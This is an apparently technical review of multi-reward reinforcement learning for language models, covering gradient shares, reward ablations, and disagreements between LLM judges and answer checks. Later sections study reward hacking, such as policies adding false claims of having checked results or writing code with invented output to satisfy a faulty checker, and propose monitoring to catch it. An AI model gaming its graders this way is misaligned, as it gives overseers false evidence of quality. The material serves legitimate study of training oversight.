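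The better order is also unclear from entropy, since the same pattern led to two different recommendations. A high-entropy model explores more, which helps when a later stage needs new solutions, but it also makes more errors on tasks that need one exact answer. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much entropy the model has left and how much exploration the next task requires.

### The order in developers' pipelines

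Published pipelines from 2025 tend to put general or preference-based training late. Li and colleagues describe four stages of supervised and reinforcement learning for Qwen3, starting with reasoning and moving on to non-reasoning and general tasks. Cohere built Command A by alternating between training separate expert models and merging their parameters, then finished with preference alignment.

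DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking is a reason to keep the preference stage short, but a short stage at the beginning would limit exposure to the reward model just as well as one at the end. The experiments on forgetting and rigidity instead address how much of each skill remains after training, and they do not consistently favour a late preference stage.

Merging avoids the need to choose an order, but it worked poorly in both studies that tried it. Li and colleagues merged four models, each trained on one task. The result scored 67.5 on creative writing, compared with 74.2 for the original model and 83.0 after joint training. Cai and colleagues' merged Qwen model did well on mathematics, averaging 59.6, but scored only 6.9 on chat. Neither team gave its merged model further preference training, which Command A's pipeline adds after merging.

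## Which reward ends up shaping the model

A benchmark score after training reflects the combined effect of every reward used in training. To find out how much one reward contributed, researchers can measure how much of each update comes from it, retrain the model without it, or retrain with a different weight on it. A reward can look dominant by one of these methods and unimportant by another.

### Three measures of dominance

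GRPO's advantage is a sum with one term per reward, so the gradient also splits into one part per reward, apart from the effects of clipping and the drift penalty. If g_k is the part from reward k and g is the sum of all the parts, the reward's share of the update is

$$s_k = \frac{g_k \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, but some can be negative. Suppose a model has two parameters, correctness contributes (3, 0) and the rubric contributes (−1, 1). The update is (2, 1), and the shares are 1.2 and −0.2. The rubric's contribution is nearly half as large as correctness's, but the update still moves the model against the rubric. Comparing only the sizes of the contributions is simpler but misses this conflict.

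The removal effect is the difference in a measured behaviour, such as accuracy, between a model trained with all the rewards and one trained without reward k. The weight effect is the change in that behaviour when reward k's weight moves from one positive value to another. Measuring either effect requires extra training runs, whereas a team can log gradient shares during a single run.

The measures disagree most clearly when rewards overlap. If a rubric score always equals the result of the answer check, each reward supplies half the gradient. Removing either one leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because standardisation cancels the halving of the total reward. Measured by removal, neither reward has any effect, although together they determine every update.

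The measures can also disagree because of timing. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the models learned to stay within the length limit before their accuracy recovered. A reward that the model learns to satisfy early has a small gradient share over the whole run, but it may have permanently changed the policy in the first 100 steps. Removing the reward at step 100 would not reveal that effect.

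A reward's share of the gradient can also be large but mostly noise. If a judge scored responses at random, standardisation would still give its scores full weight in every update. Their effects would mostly cancel over many updates, so removing the judge might change little.

A weight sweep can fail to show that a reward is important. In C-GRPO's sweep, average scores peaked at a rubric weight of 0.3, and near a peak, small changes in weight have little effect even if removing the reward would lower scores a lot. GRPO also cancels out the size of any positive weight in groups where only the rubric score varies, so lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 changes nothing in those groups, but lowering it to 0 removes their whole signal.

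Under GRPO, removing a reward also changes the scale of the remaining rewards. In the earlier group of eight answers with a judge's score from 0 to 10, correctness moved each advantage by 0.24. Without the judge's score, it would move each advantage by 1, about four times as much. If retraining without the judge gives different results, the cause could therefore be either the missing score or the greater influence of correctness.

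### Gradient share in a two-reward run

*Two is better than one* also directly measures each reward's contribution to the gradient. It combines a voting reward with a reward for the model's confidence, or self-certainty. The voting reward is the share of the group's readable answers that match the rollout's own answer, plus a small bonus for boxing it. The self-certainty reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Neither reward uses a rubric or compares the answer with a known one.

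The self-certainty and voting rewards each had a weight of 0.5. When the recipe added them before standardising, the self-certainty part of the gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the voting part throughout training. When it standardised them separately, the two parts were similar in size, with the voting part slightly larger.

The gradient measurement is not fully independent of the spread formula. It is taken at the tokens' log-probabilities, before the gradient reaches the model's parameters. There, each reward's part of the gradient is roughly its part of the advantage, copied to every token in the rollout, so the ratio of the two parts' lengths mostly reflects the ratio of the rewards' spreads. The paper argues that this ratio should carry over to the parameters because the same conversion turns both parts into parameter changes. This is only approximately true, because the conversion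 can scale some directions more than others.

The results of the removal runs depend heavily on when accuracy is measured. These runs standardised the rewards separately and omitted the full method's extra penalty for keeping responses varied. With voting alone, GSM8K accuracy reached 75.0% at step 60, slightly above the 73.2% peak with both rewards. It then fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, as the model learned to write long responses that ended in the same answer. With both rewards, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200 and collapsed after step 240.

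The self-certainty reward would seem slightly harmful if the runs were compared at step 60, but training would seem to have depended on it if they were compared at step 140. Training on self-certainty alone also ended at zero, with responses of about 100 tokens. Each result comes from one run, and the experiments never varied the two weights.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

A removal experiment with an actual rubric comes from Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to search the web and scientific papers and write long, cited reports. GPT-4.1-mini judged each report against a rubric, and GPT-4.1 added new criteria as the policy changed. The recipe also rewarded correct formatting, making up to three searches, and good citations. The citation reward was

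$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,F_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{valid}}$$

where F₁ combines how well the cited text supports each claim with whether it is relevant, and R_valid is the share of citations that point to a source the policy had actually retrieved.

Shao and colleagues copied the model at step 650 and trained both copies to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without it.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without citation reward |
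|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The 0.6-point difference is negligible, because changing the web-browsing tool moved the finished model's average by almost as much. The experiment shows that the policy could keep performing well for 650 steps without the citation reward.

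Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric reward is responsible for most of the improvement. Comparing the two copies cannot establish that, because both had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps and neither continued without the rubric. The citation reward had also converged by step 650, so further training with it would have improved the model little. In the main run, the team switched off the citation reward at the same point, but citation performance eventually dropped and they restored the reward for steps 3,350 to 4,000. The shorter experiment ended too early to detect such a slow decline.

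The benchmark scores suggest that the citation reward mattered more at the start of training. SQAv2, a set of questions about scientific literature, is the only one of the four benchmarks whose overall score includes citation precision and recall. In the main run's first 1,000 steps, SQAv2 rose by 13.5 points and the other benchmarks by 1.1 to 4.1. Over the remaining 3,000 steps, SQAv2 rose by 2.5 points and the others by 5.3 to 10.6. Across the whole run, better citations account for 11.3 of SQAv2's 16.0-point gain. The rubric may have encouraged good citations too, so these figures do not fully separate the effects of the two rewards.

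Experiments that changed the rubric's content give better evidence that the rubric matters. In 500-step runs from an earlier checkpoint, with the citation reward on throughout, using one general rubric for every question left the average score at 54.8, compared with 54.7 at the start. Rubrics written from search results raised it to 56.7. Even with the general rubric, SQAv2 rose by 7.2 points while the other three benchmarks fell, which again suggests that the citation reward contributed to the early gains.

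The team also trained a model on purely random rewards, and it did worse than the rubric-trained models, so the gains would not have come from just any training. But if the random rewards also replaced the citation reward, we can't tell from this comparison which real reward produced the gains.

GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training and also scored ResearchQA, but other models scored the remaining three benchmarks, so sharing a judge between training and evaluation is a smaller problem here than in many studies. The training reward was a poor guide to quality. A model that skipped the supervised stage earned the highest training reward but scored far lower on the benchmarks.

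### Removing the answer reward

DR Tulu has no separate answer check to remove, but Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) removed an answer reward in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, a study of scientific argument. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on tasks such as finding claims in grant abstracts and replying to peer reviewers.

Their answer reward compares the response with a reference, using exact match, F1 or word overlap depending on the task. A faithfulness reward uses a language-inference model to estimate whether the reasoning and the answer are consistent. An attribution reward measures how much of the reasoning comes from the source text, and a format reward checks the structure. They trained one model with all four rewards, then removed one reward at a time.

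The accuracy and F1 columns show averages over four classification tasks. F1 here gives rare labels more influence than accuracy does. The last two columns show ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, for replies to reviewers and for questions about research papers.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 | Replies | Paper questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 69.4 | 62.9 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
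| No answer reward | 38.6 | 29.6 | 7.7 | 16.1 |
| No attribution reward | 64.3 | 52.9 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| No format reward | 71.9 | 57.9 | 19.7 | 14.5 |
| No faithfulness reward | 79.8 | 58.4 | 20.7 | 22.9 |

Removing the answer reward lowered scores on classification and replies far more than removing any other reward. This is partly because the answer reward uses largely the same metrics as the evaluation. On the paper questions, which the team left out of reinforcement learning, removing it lowered ROUGE-L by less than one point, and of two other text measures, one rose and the other fell.

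Removing the faithfulness reward raised average accuracy by 10.3 points but lowered average F1 by 4.5. Much of the discrepancy comes from one task, deciding whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on that task rose from 71.0% to 99.5%, while F1 fell from 43.2 to 33.3. If 99.5% of the test items belonged to the "neither" category, a model that always chose it would get these scores. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence of better reasoning.

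Claim detection improved on both measures without the faithfulness reward, from 84.8% to 99.0% in accuracy and from 82.5 to 95.4 in F1, so guessing the most common label does not explain every gain. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suspect that the model was exploiting weaknesses in the metrics. They kept the faithfulness reward to reduce logical errors, but without human ratings of the reasoning, their results cannot show whether it did.

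The attribution result is also hard to interpret because the recipe multiplies the total reward by a gate that depends partly on how much the reasoning overlaps with the source. If the gate stayed in place when the attribution reward was removed, the model was still rewarded for using the source text, so the comparison understates the effect of rewarding attribution.

*Rubric as Reward*, a different work from Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*, reports a similar gap between accuracy and reasoning quality. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on logic problems under five reward conditions, which drew on a rubric with five criteria. Programs can check the answer, the format and, with the theorem prover Z3, the validity of each step. The other two criteria, how well the response uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete, require judgement.

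The best condition scored the machine-checkable criteria separately and reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline. On 166 test problems, the difference is 11 correct answers, and each score has a standard error of about 3.9 points. Reinforcement learning improved results on the checkable criteria but worsened them on the judged ones. Some conditions had nearly the same accuracy but very different reasoning quality, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that the choice between their rewards mattered.

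The paper also claims that separate criteria work better than a single composite of the same checks. In ordinary GRPO, the optimiser receives one total per response, so splitting a weighted sum into named criteria changes nothing by itself. Any difference must come from new weights, partial credit or normalisation.

### ReFIne's removals

A reward's name can be a poor guide to what it changes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained models to solve mathematics problems in tagged sections, including a restatement of the problem, a list of facts, a plan and a self-assessment with a confidence score from 0 to 10. After supervised training, they used GRPO with four rewards at equal weight, for a correct answer, the right tags, references back to earlier sections, and accurate confidence. The reference reward only requires the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" to appear in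 the reasoning. The confidence reward is

$$r_{\text{conf}} = 1 - (p - c)^2$$

where p is the stated confidence divided by 10 and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A missing confidence score costs 1.

For a model that is usually confident, the confidence reward works largely as a second correctness reward. At a stated confidence of p, a correct answer earns 2p − 1 more than a wrong one, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9 (9 out of 10).

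Sun and colleagues removed the reference and confidence rewards, one at a time, from the training recipe for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows averages over four benchmarks. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 55.7% | 0.196 |
| No reference reward | 53.4% | 0.242 |
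| No confidence reward | 55.1% | 0.116 |

Removing the confidence reward reduced the calibration error on three of the four benchmarks, although Sun and colleagues describe calibration as worse without it. Removing the reference reward increased the error and lowered accuracy on all four. The confidence reward may have been unnecessary because supervised training had already taught the model to state its confidence, which every version did in at least 98.6% of responses. That would not explain why the error fell on three benchmarks when the reward was removed.

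The team tested each model ten times, but those repeated tests do not measure how much results vary between training runs, and the team appears to have done only one training run for each removal. They also kept the correctness and tag rewards in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether either dominates. *Atlas* has a similar gap because it tested removing the format and model-selection rewards but not the answer reward.

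### An experiment that would separate the effects

One-at-a-time removals cannot reveal that two rewards substitute for each other. A factorial experiment can, because it trains a model on every combination. For an answer check and a rubric, it needs four versions. Let M₁₁ be the score with both rewards, M₁₀ with the check alone, M₀₁ with the rubric alone and M₀₀ with neither. The interaction between the two is

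$$I = (M_{11} - M_{10}) - (M_{01} - M_{00})$$

Suppose a model scores 59 when trained with both the rubric and the check, 58 with the check alone, 57 with the rubric alone and 50 with neither. Removing both rewards lowers the score by 9 points, but removing only the rubric lowers it by 1 and removing only the check lowers it by 2, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. The rubric adds 1 point when the check is present and 7 when it is absent, so the interaction is 1 − 7 = −6. The negative sign shows that much of the gain from one reward overlaps with the gain from the other.

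Adding a format reward makes eight combinations. Four training runs of each would total 32, and the average effect of each reward would be the difference between the 16 runs that used it and the 16 that did not. Verma calculates that this is about enough to detect a difference of 5 points. Estimating an interaction as precisely would take about four times as many runs.

The prompts should be the same in every run, since Yin and colleagues found that changing the prompts could matter as much as changing the reward. Each problem needs both a known answer and a rubric. For the combination with none of the rewards, a team could use random rewards, as in DR Tulu, to detect changes that the optimiser causes by itself.

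An extra control could account for GRPO's rescaling by shuffling the rubric scores among rollouts for the same prompt instead of deleting them. Shuffling keeps the spread of the scores but breaks their link to the rollouts, so the other rewards would not gain influence just because the rubric score was removed. Comparing the shuffled runs with ordinary removals would show how much of the removal effect comes from rescaling.

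To test timing, the team could leave a reward out from the start in some runs and remove it halfway through in others. A few runs at a second positive weight would measure the effect of its weight. If the team also logged each reward's part of the gradient, one experiment would provide all three measures. The final evaluation should include the answer check, a judge and rubrics that training did not use, and human ratings of a sample of the reasoning.

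The compute required explains why nobody seems to have published such an experiment. One GRPO run in the ReFIne study takes about two days, so 32 similar runs would take about 64 days on the same hardware. DR Tulu's main run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours, and Shao and colleagues say that testing every combination of their auxiliary rewards was beyond their budget. A version with only the answer check and the rubric, at four runs per combination, would take about a month at ReFIne's scale. Finding out whether the same reward still dominates in a larger model would require repeating the experiment with one.

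## What it means when the judge and the answer check disagree

A judge and an answer check will disagree on some responses, whatever weights a recipe gives them. Those responses are a good place to look for faults in the reward, but the disagreement alone does not show which score is wrong, if either is.

| | Answer check: right | Answer check: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High judge score | Probably a good response | Reward hacking, a judge that cannot spot the error, a false rejection by the check, or sound work with a late slip |
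| Low judge score | A lucky guess, invalid reasoning, or a poor rubric | Probably a bad response |

A team has to choose a cut-off between high and low judge scores, such as 0.7, and keep it fixed throughout training so that counts of agreement and disagreement stay comparable. The judge and the answer check can also agree on a flawed solution. If a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s and the judge misses the error, the solution gets a high judge score and passes the answer check.

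### High scores on wrong answers

False rejections by the answer check are the easiest explanation to test, because a person can compare the response's answer with the reference answer in seconds. On four mathematics collections, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that two rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 5% to 22% of correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

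When the answer check rejects a response, a high judge score makes it more likely that the check is wrong. Suppose the check rejects 1,000 responses, 100 of which are correct, and the judge gives high scores to 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge then scores 90 correct and 180 wrong responses highly, so a third of the high-scoring responses were falsely rejected, compared with a tenth of all rejected responses.

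If the judge gives a high score to a wrong answer, it may lack the knowledge to detect the error. Rescoring the response with the reference answer provided tests this, because the score should drop if missing knowledge was the cause. The problem can grow during training even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge, because a better policy's mistakes are more plausible. In *Checking the Checkers*, one judge without reference answers detected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

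The judge's high score may also be fair when the answer is wrong. In a sample from Xie and colleagues, 49.9% of the steps in responses with wrong answers were correct, and a rubric that grades method should give credit for them.

A team can look for reward hacking by checking whether a feature the judge overvalues is more common in the trained policy's wrong answers than in the starting model's. It can also score both sets of wrong answers with a judge from another model family.

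### Low scores on right answers

When the judge gives a correct answer a low score, the response often has a real flaw. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of correct rollouts in several models. In Xie and colleagues' sample, 18.2% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong. A team can check for a lucky guess or a memorised answer by changing the numbers in the problem and asking again, since a sound method should still work.

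The rubric may also be too narrow. A solution that divides 16 by 64 to get 0.25 and rewrites that as 1/4 is valid, but under the earlier rubric it doesn't earn the 5 points for dividing the top and bottom by a common factor.

Penalising every flawed but correct response may be a mistake early in training. *FAPO* reports that such responses help a model improve quickly at first, and only later keep it stuck in unreliable reasoning.

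Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, tested whether the reasoning helps to produce the right answer. They trained one model, the planner, to write only the reasoning. A second model, which they kept frozen, read that reasoning and wrote the answer or program. They measured the frozen model's success rate with and without the planner's reasoning, and called the difference u the uplift. The planner's reward was

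$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{check}} + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where R_check is the result of the answer check or tests, and q is a quality score from 0 to 1. A reward model trained on rubric-based marks supplied q, so this was not an off-the-shelf rubric judge.

The table shows the share of 1,228 programming tasks solved by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 planner and its frozen partner.

| Planner's training reward | Tasks solved |
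|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Check only | 52.3% |
| Check and quality score | 51.6% |
| Quality × uplift only | 52.7% |
| Check and quality × uplift | 54.9% |

A model trained with the quality score but without the uplift solved nine fewer tasks than one trained with the check alone. That difference is too small to show harm, but it suggests no benefit. Training with the full reward led to 32 more solved tasks than the check alone. It also gave better results on all eight programming and mathematics benchmarks for each of three models, with average gains of 0.8 to 4.5 points.

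Han and colleagues explain that a reward model can score reasoning highly even when it is too abstract or misleading to use. Their results support rewarding useful reasoning. However, the results do not measure how often correct answers came with bad reasoning, which is the problem in the paper's title. When reasoning lowers the success rate, the formula also oddly penalizes higher-quality reasoning more. With an uplift of −1/3, reasoning of quality 0.9 loses 0.15, while reasoning of quality 0.3 loses 0.05.

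### A monitoring procedure

A team can watch for these problems during training with a set of prompts that have both known answers and rubrics.

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred such prompts and never train on them. Include every type of question that the answer check can handle.
2. At each checkpoint, answer the same prompts and record both scores for every response. Count the responses in each cell of the table, in total and by type of question.
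3. Plot the judge's average score on verified-wrong answers separately from its average on right ones.
4. Have people read a random sample from both disagreement cells, including some from the starting model, and record which explanation fits each response.
5. Correct the cause they find most often, then score the saved responses again.

Suppose a team tests 200 responses at two checkpoints. High scores average 0.9 and low scores average 0.4.

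| | Step 0 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high score | 70 | 72 |
| Right, low score | 30 | 28 |
| Wrong, high score | 20 | 55 |
| Wrong, low score | 80 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average judge score, all answers | 0.625 | 0.718 |
| Average judge score, right answers | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average judge score, wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.675 |

The average judge score rises by 0.093 while accuracy stays flat. Nearly 95% of the rise comes from wrong answers. If it had come from right answers, better explanations would be a plausible cause.

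People read all 20 high-scoring wrong answers from step 0 and a sample of 25 of the 55 from step 400. Three of the 20 include a claim that the result was checked but no actual check, compared with 15 of the 25. At that rate, about 33 of the 55 would include such a claim, compared with three at step 0, so these claims could explain about 30 of the 35 additional high-scoring wrong answers. The team has good reason to suspect reward hacking and can tell the judge to ignore unsupported claims of checking.

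If most of the 25 cases had been correct answers that the answer check wrongly rejected, the team should have repaired the check instead. Giving rubric credit only to answers that pass the check would stop the false claims from earning reward, but every wrongly rejected answer would then lose its rubric credit as well as its correctness reward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced the same divergence deliberately. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with faulty checkers and tracked the reward each checker gave and the true accuracy. One checker accepted answers that were close but wrong. By about step 50, the policy had learned to give answers that this checker nearly always accepted, so accuracy stopped improving.

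A checker that accepted any response containing a certain keyword did far more damage, because the keyword led the policy to write code with invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 0.6% with this checker, compared with 85.6% with a correct one. The keyword was rare at first, so the checker's initial error rate was a poor indicator of the eventual damage.

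The procedure covers only questions with known answers, so it could miss a policy that behaves well on mathematics but exploits the judge on requests for advice. A team can use separate checks like those in RLR³ for criteria that a program can verify, but the other criteria need another reference.

### A panel of judges in place of an answer key

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as that reference. They trained separate policies with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, then had the panel score the same responses against the same rubrics. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must therefore come from the judges, not the rubrics.

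At checkpoints 25 steps apart, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel judges rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of a criterion, N_k is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J_k is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over all criteria and test prompts.

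| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training, medicine | Exploitation rate, medicine | Agreement with panel before training, science | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often: it accepted responses that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, inferred something the response never stated, or accepted related but imprecise content. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

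The 65% figure covers only new credit, so it does not mean that 65% of the policy's total reward was false. It can also rise when real improvement slows, because a larger share of the new credit then comes from the judge's mistakes. HealthBench scores provide separate evidence that the policy got worse. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316.

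The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. Individual panel judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored just over 80, so it matched the experts about as closely as the panel judges did. Some of the exploitation measured under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be the panel's error. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports the contrast between the two training judges.

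The team looked for gaps in the rubric itself by having the panel compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained by GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. These losses fit the earlier finding that responses grew longer under rubrics that mostly list things to include.

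The reversal may be partly due to the panel's instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to score conciseness and mark down long lists with several errors. No human readers compared the same pairs, so the 78.4% shows that the rubric omitted qualities the instructions rewarded, but not that patients or doctors would prefer the untrained model.

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy. They sample responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less likely the same responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the weaker judge's score never showed when to stop training.

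### Which judge errors carry over to new questions

Plesner and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They selected 12 judges from 52 candidates and compared the policies trained with them, using three frontier models as references. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average only 0.010 below those trained with the best judge for each test, and grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the reference models. But they chose Gemma after seeing the results, so another project cannot assume the same outcome.

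On HealthBench's hard questions, agreement with the reference models again did not predict which judge would be best for training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but training with Gemma produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy scoring lower than it had before training.

One possible reason is that an error shared by all eight responses to a prompt cancels out in GRPO, whereas wrongly crediting one response can change the ranking.

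Random errors also do less harm than errors that the policy can learn to trigger. If a checker wrongly accepts a share a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones, purely at random, the average gap in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

When a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the reward gap is 70% of its full size and still favours correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance for reversed rewards depends on the model.

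In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined which systematic errors the policy inherits. In 814 runs, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct rather than giving a rubric score.

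Errors about single answers were mostly limited to the training questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions and 3 points on new ones.

The judge's errors spread much further when they affect a whole type of question. At its strictest setting, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. The trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it had known all of them before training. When Yue and Vance prevented it from replying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

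To test the cause directly, they also changed only the verdicts on those 12 training answers, in a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Accepting all 12 led Llama to refuse to answer for 5% of the new former-state capitals, and rejecting all 12 led it to refuse for 90%.

The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or refusal rates. Policies trained with the judges refused to give an answer they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges did not help either, because the judges tended to reject the same right answers. The monitoring procedure therefore counts disagreements by type of question.

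An answer check that rejects right answers can teach a model to stop answering. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers across all question types, and four of six Qwen runs learned to reply "I don't know" to everything.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues measured average scores, which can stay high even when a policy starts failing one type of question, and they did not test for biases that a policy could exploit. The losses are also similar in size. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge reduced scores by 3.9 points on HealthBench at the end of training, while the cheapest judge that Plesner and colleagues recommend reduced them by 6.2 points on their mixed HealthBench test.

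Mahmoud and colleagues found that false credit spread to new prompts, whereas Yue and Vance found that rewarded wrong answers mostly did not. The difference probably depends on whether the policy can reuse what was rewarded. Naming the wrong capital city helps on only one question, but covering a criterion vaguely can earn credit on many. Yue and Vance found an exception of this kind in their own experiments. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

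A cheap judge can be good enough for average performance if its errors are scattered or affect every response to a prompt alike. It is riskier if it tends to score one style too high or answers to one type of question too low. Yue and Vance tested only short answers with a reward for refusing, so it is unclear how often a rubric judge would make a policy abandon a whole topic in longer writing.

### Predicting judge failures before training

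A team can also look for exploitable errors before it trains anything. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the observation that a policy can learn a flaw only if it sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. For each flaw they calculate

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share in which the starting policy produces the flaw, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses a step, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and is accepted half the time earns about 5 rewards a step. A flaw that appears in 0.3% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7, so the method predicts that the policy will exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is worse at catching the rare one.

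One study tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with seven judges that compared its answers with references. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The researchers recorded predictions before ten further runs and correctly named the first exploited flaw in nine.

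Exploitation of the judge occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. GRPO therefore gives that response a large advantage. A team that audits a judge only on easy questions could miss this exploitation.

The experiments made exploitation more likely than usual, because Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on examples of the flaws, which it otherwise almost never produced. In three control runs without those examples, the model exploited none of the flaws within 300 steps. The method also predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits, and in several runs the policy later switched to one that the judge accepted more often. The audit covers only flaws that someone has thought to test, so a team still needs to read new disagreements between the judge and the answer check during training.
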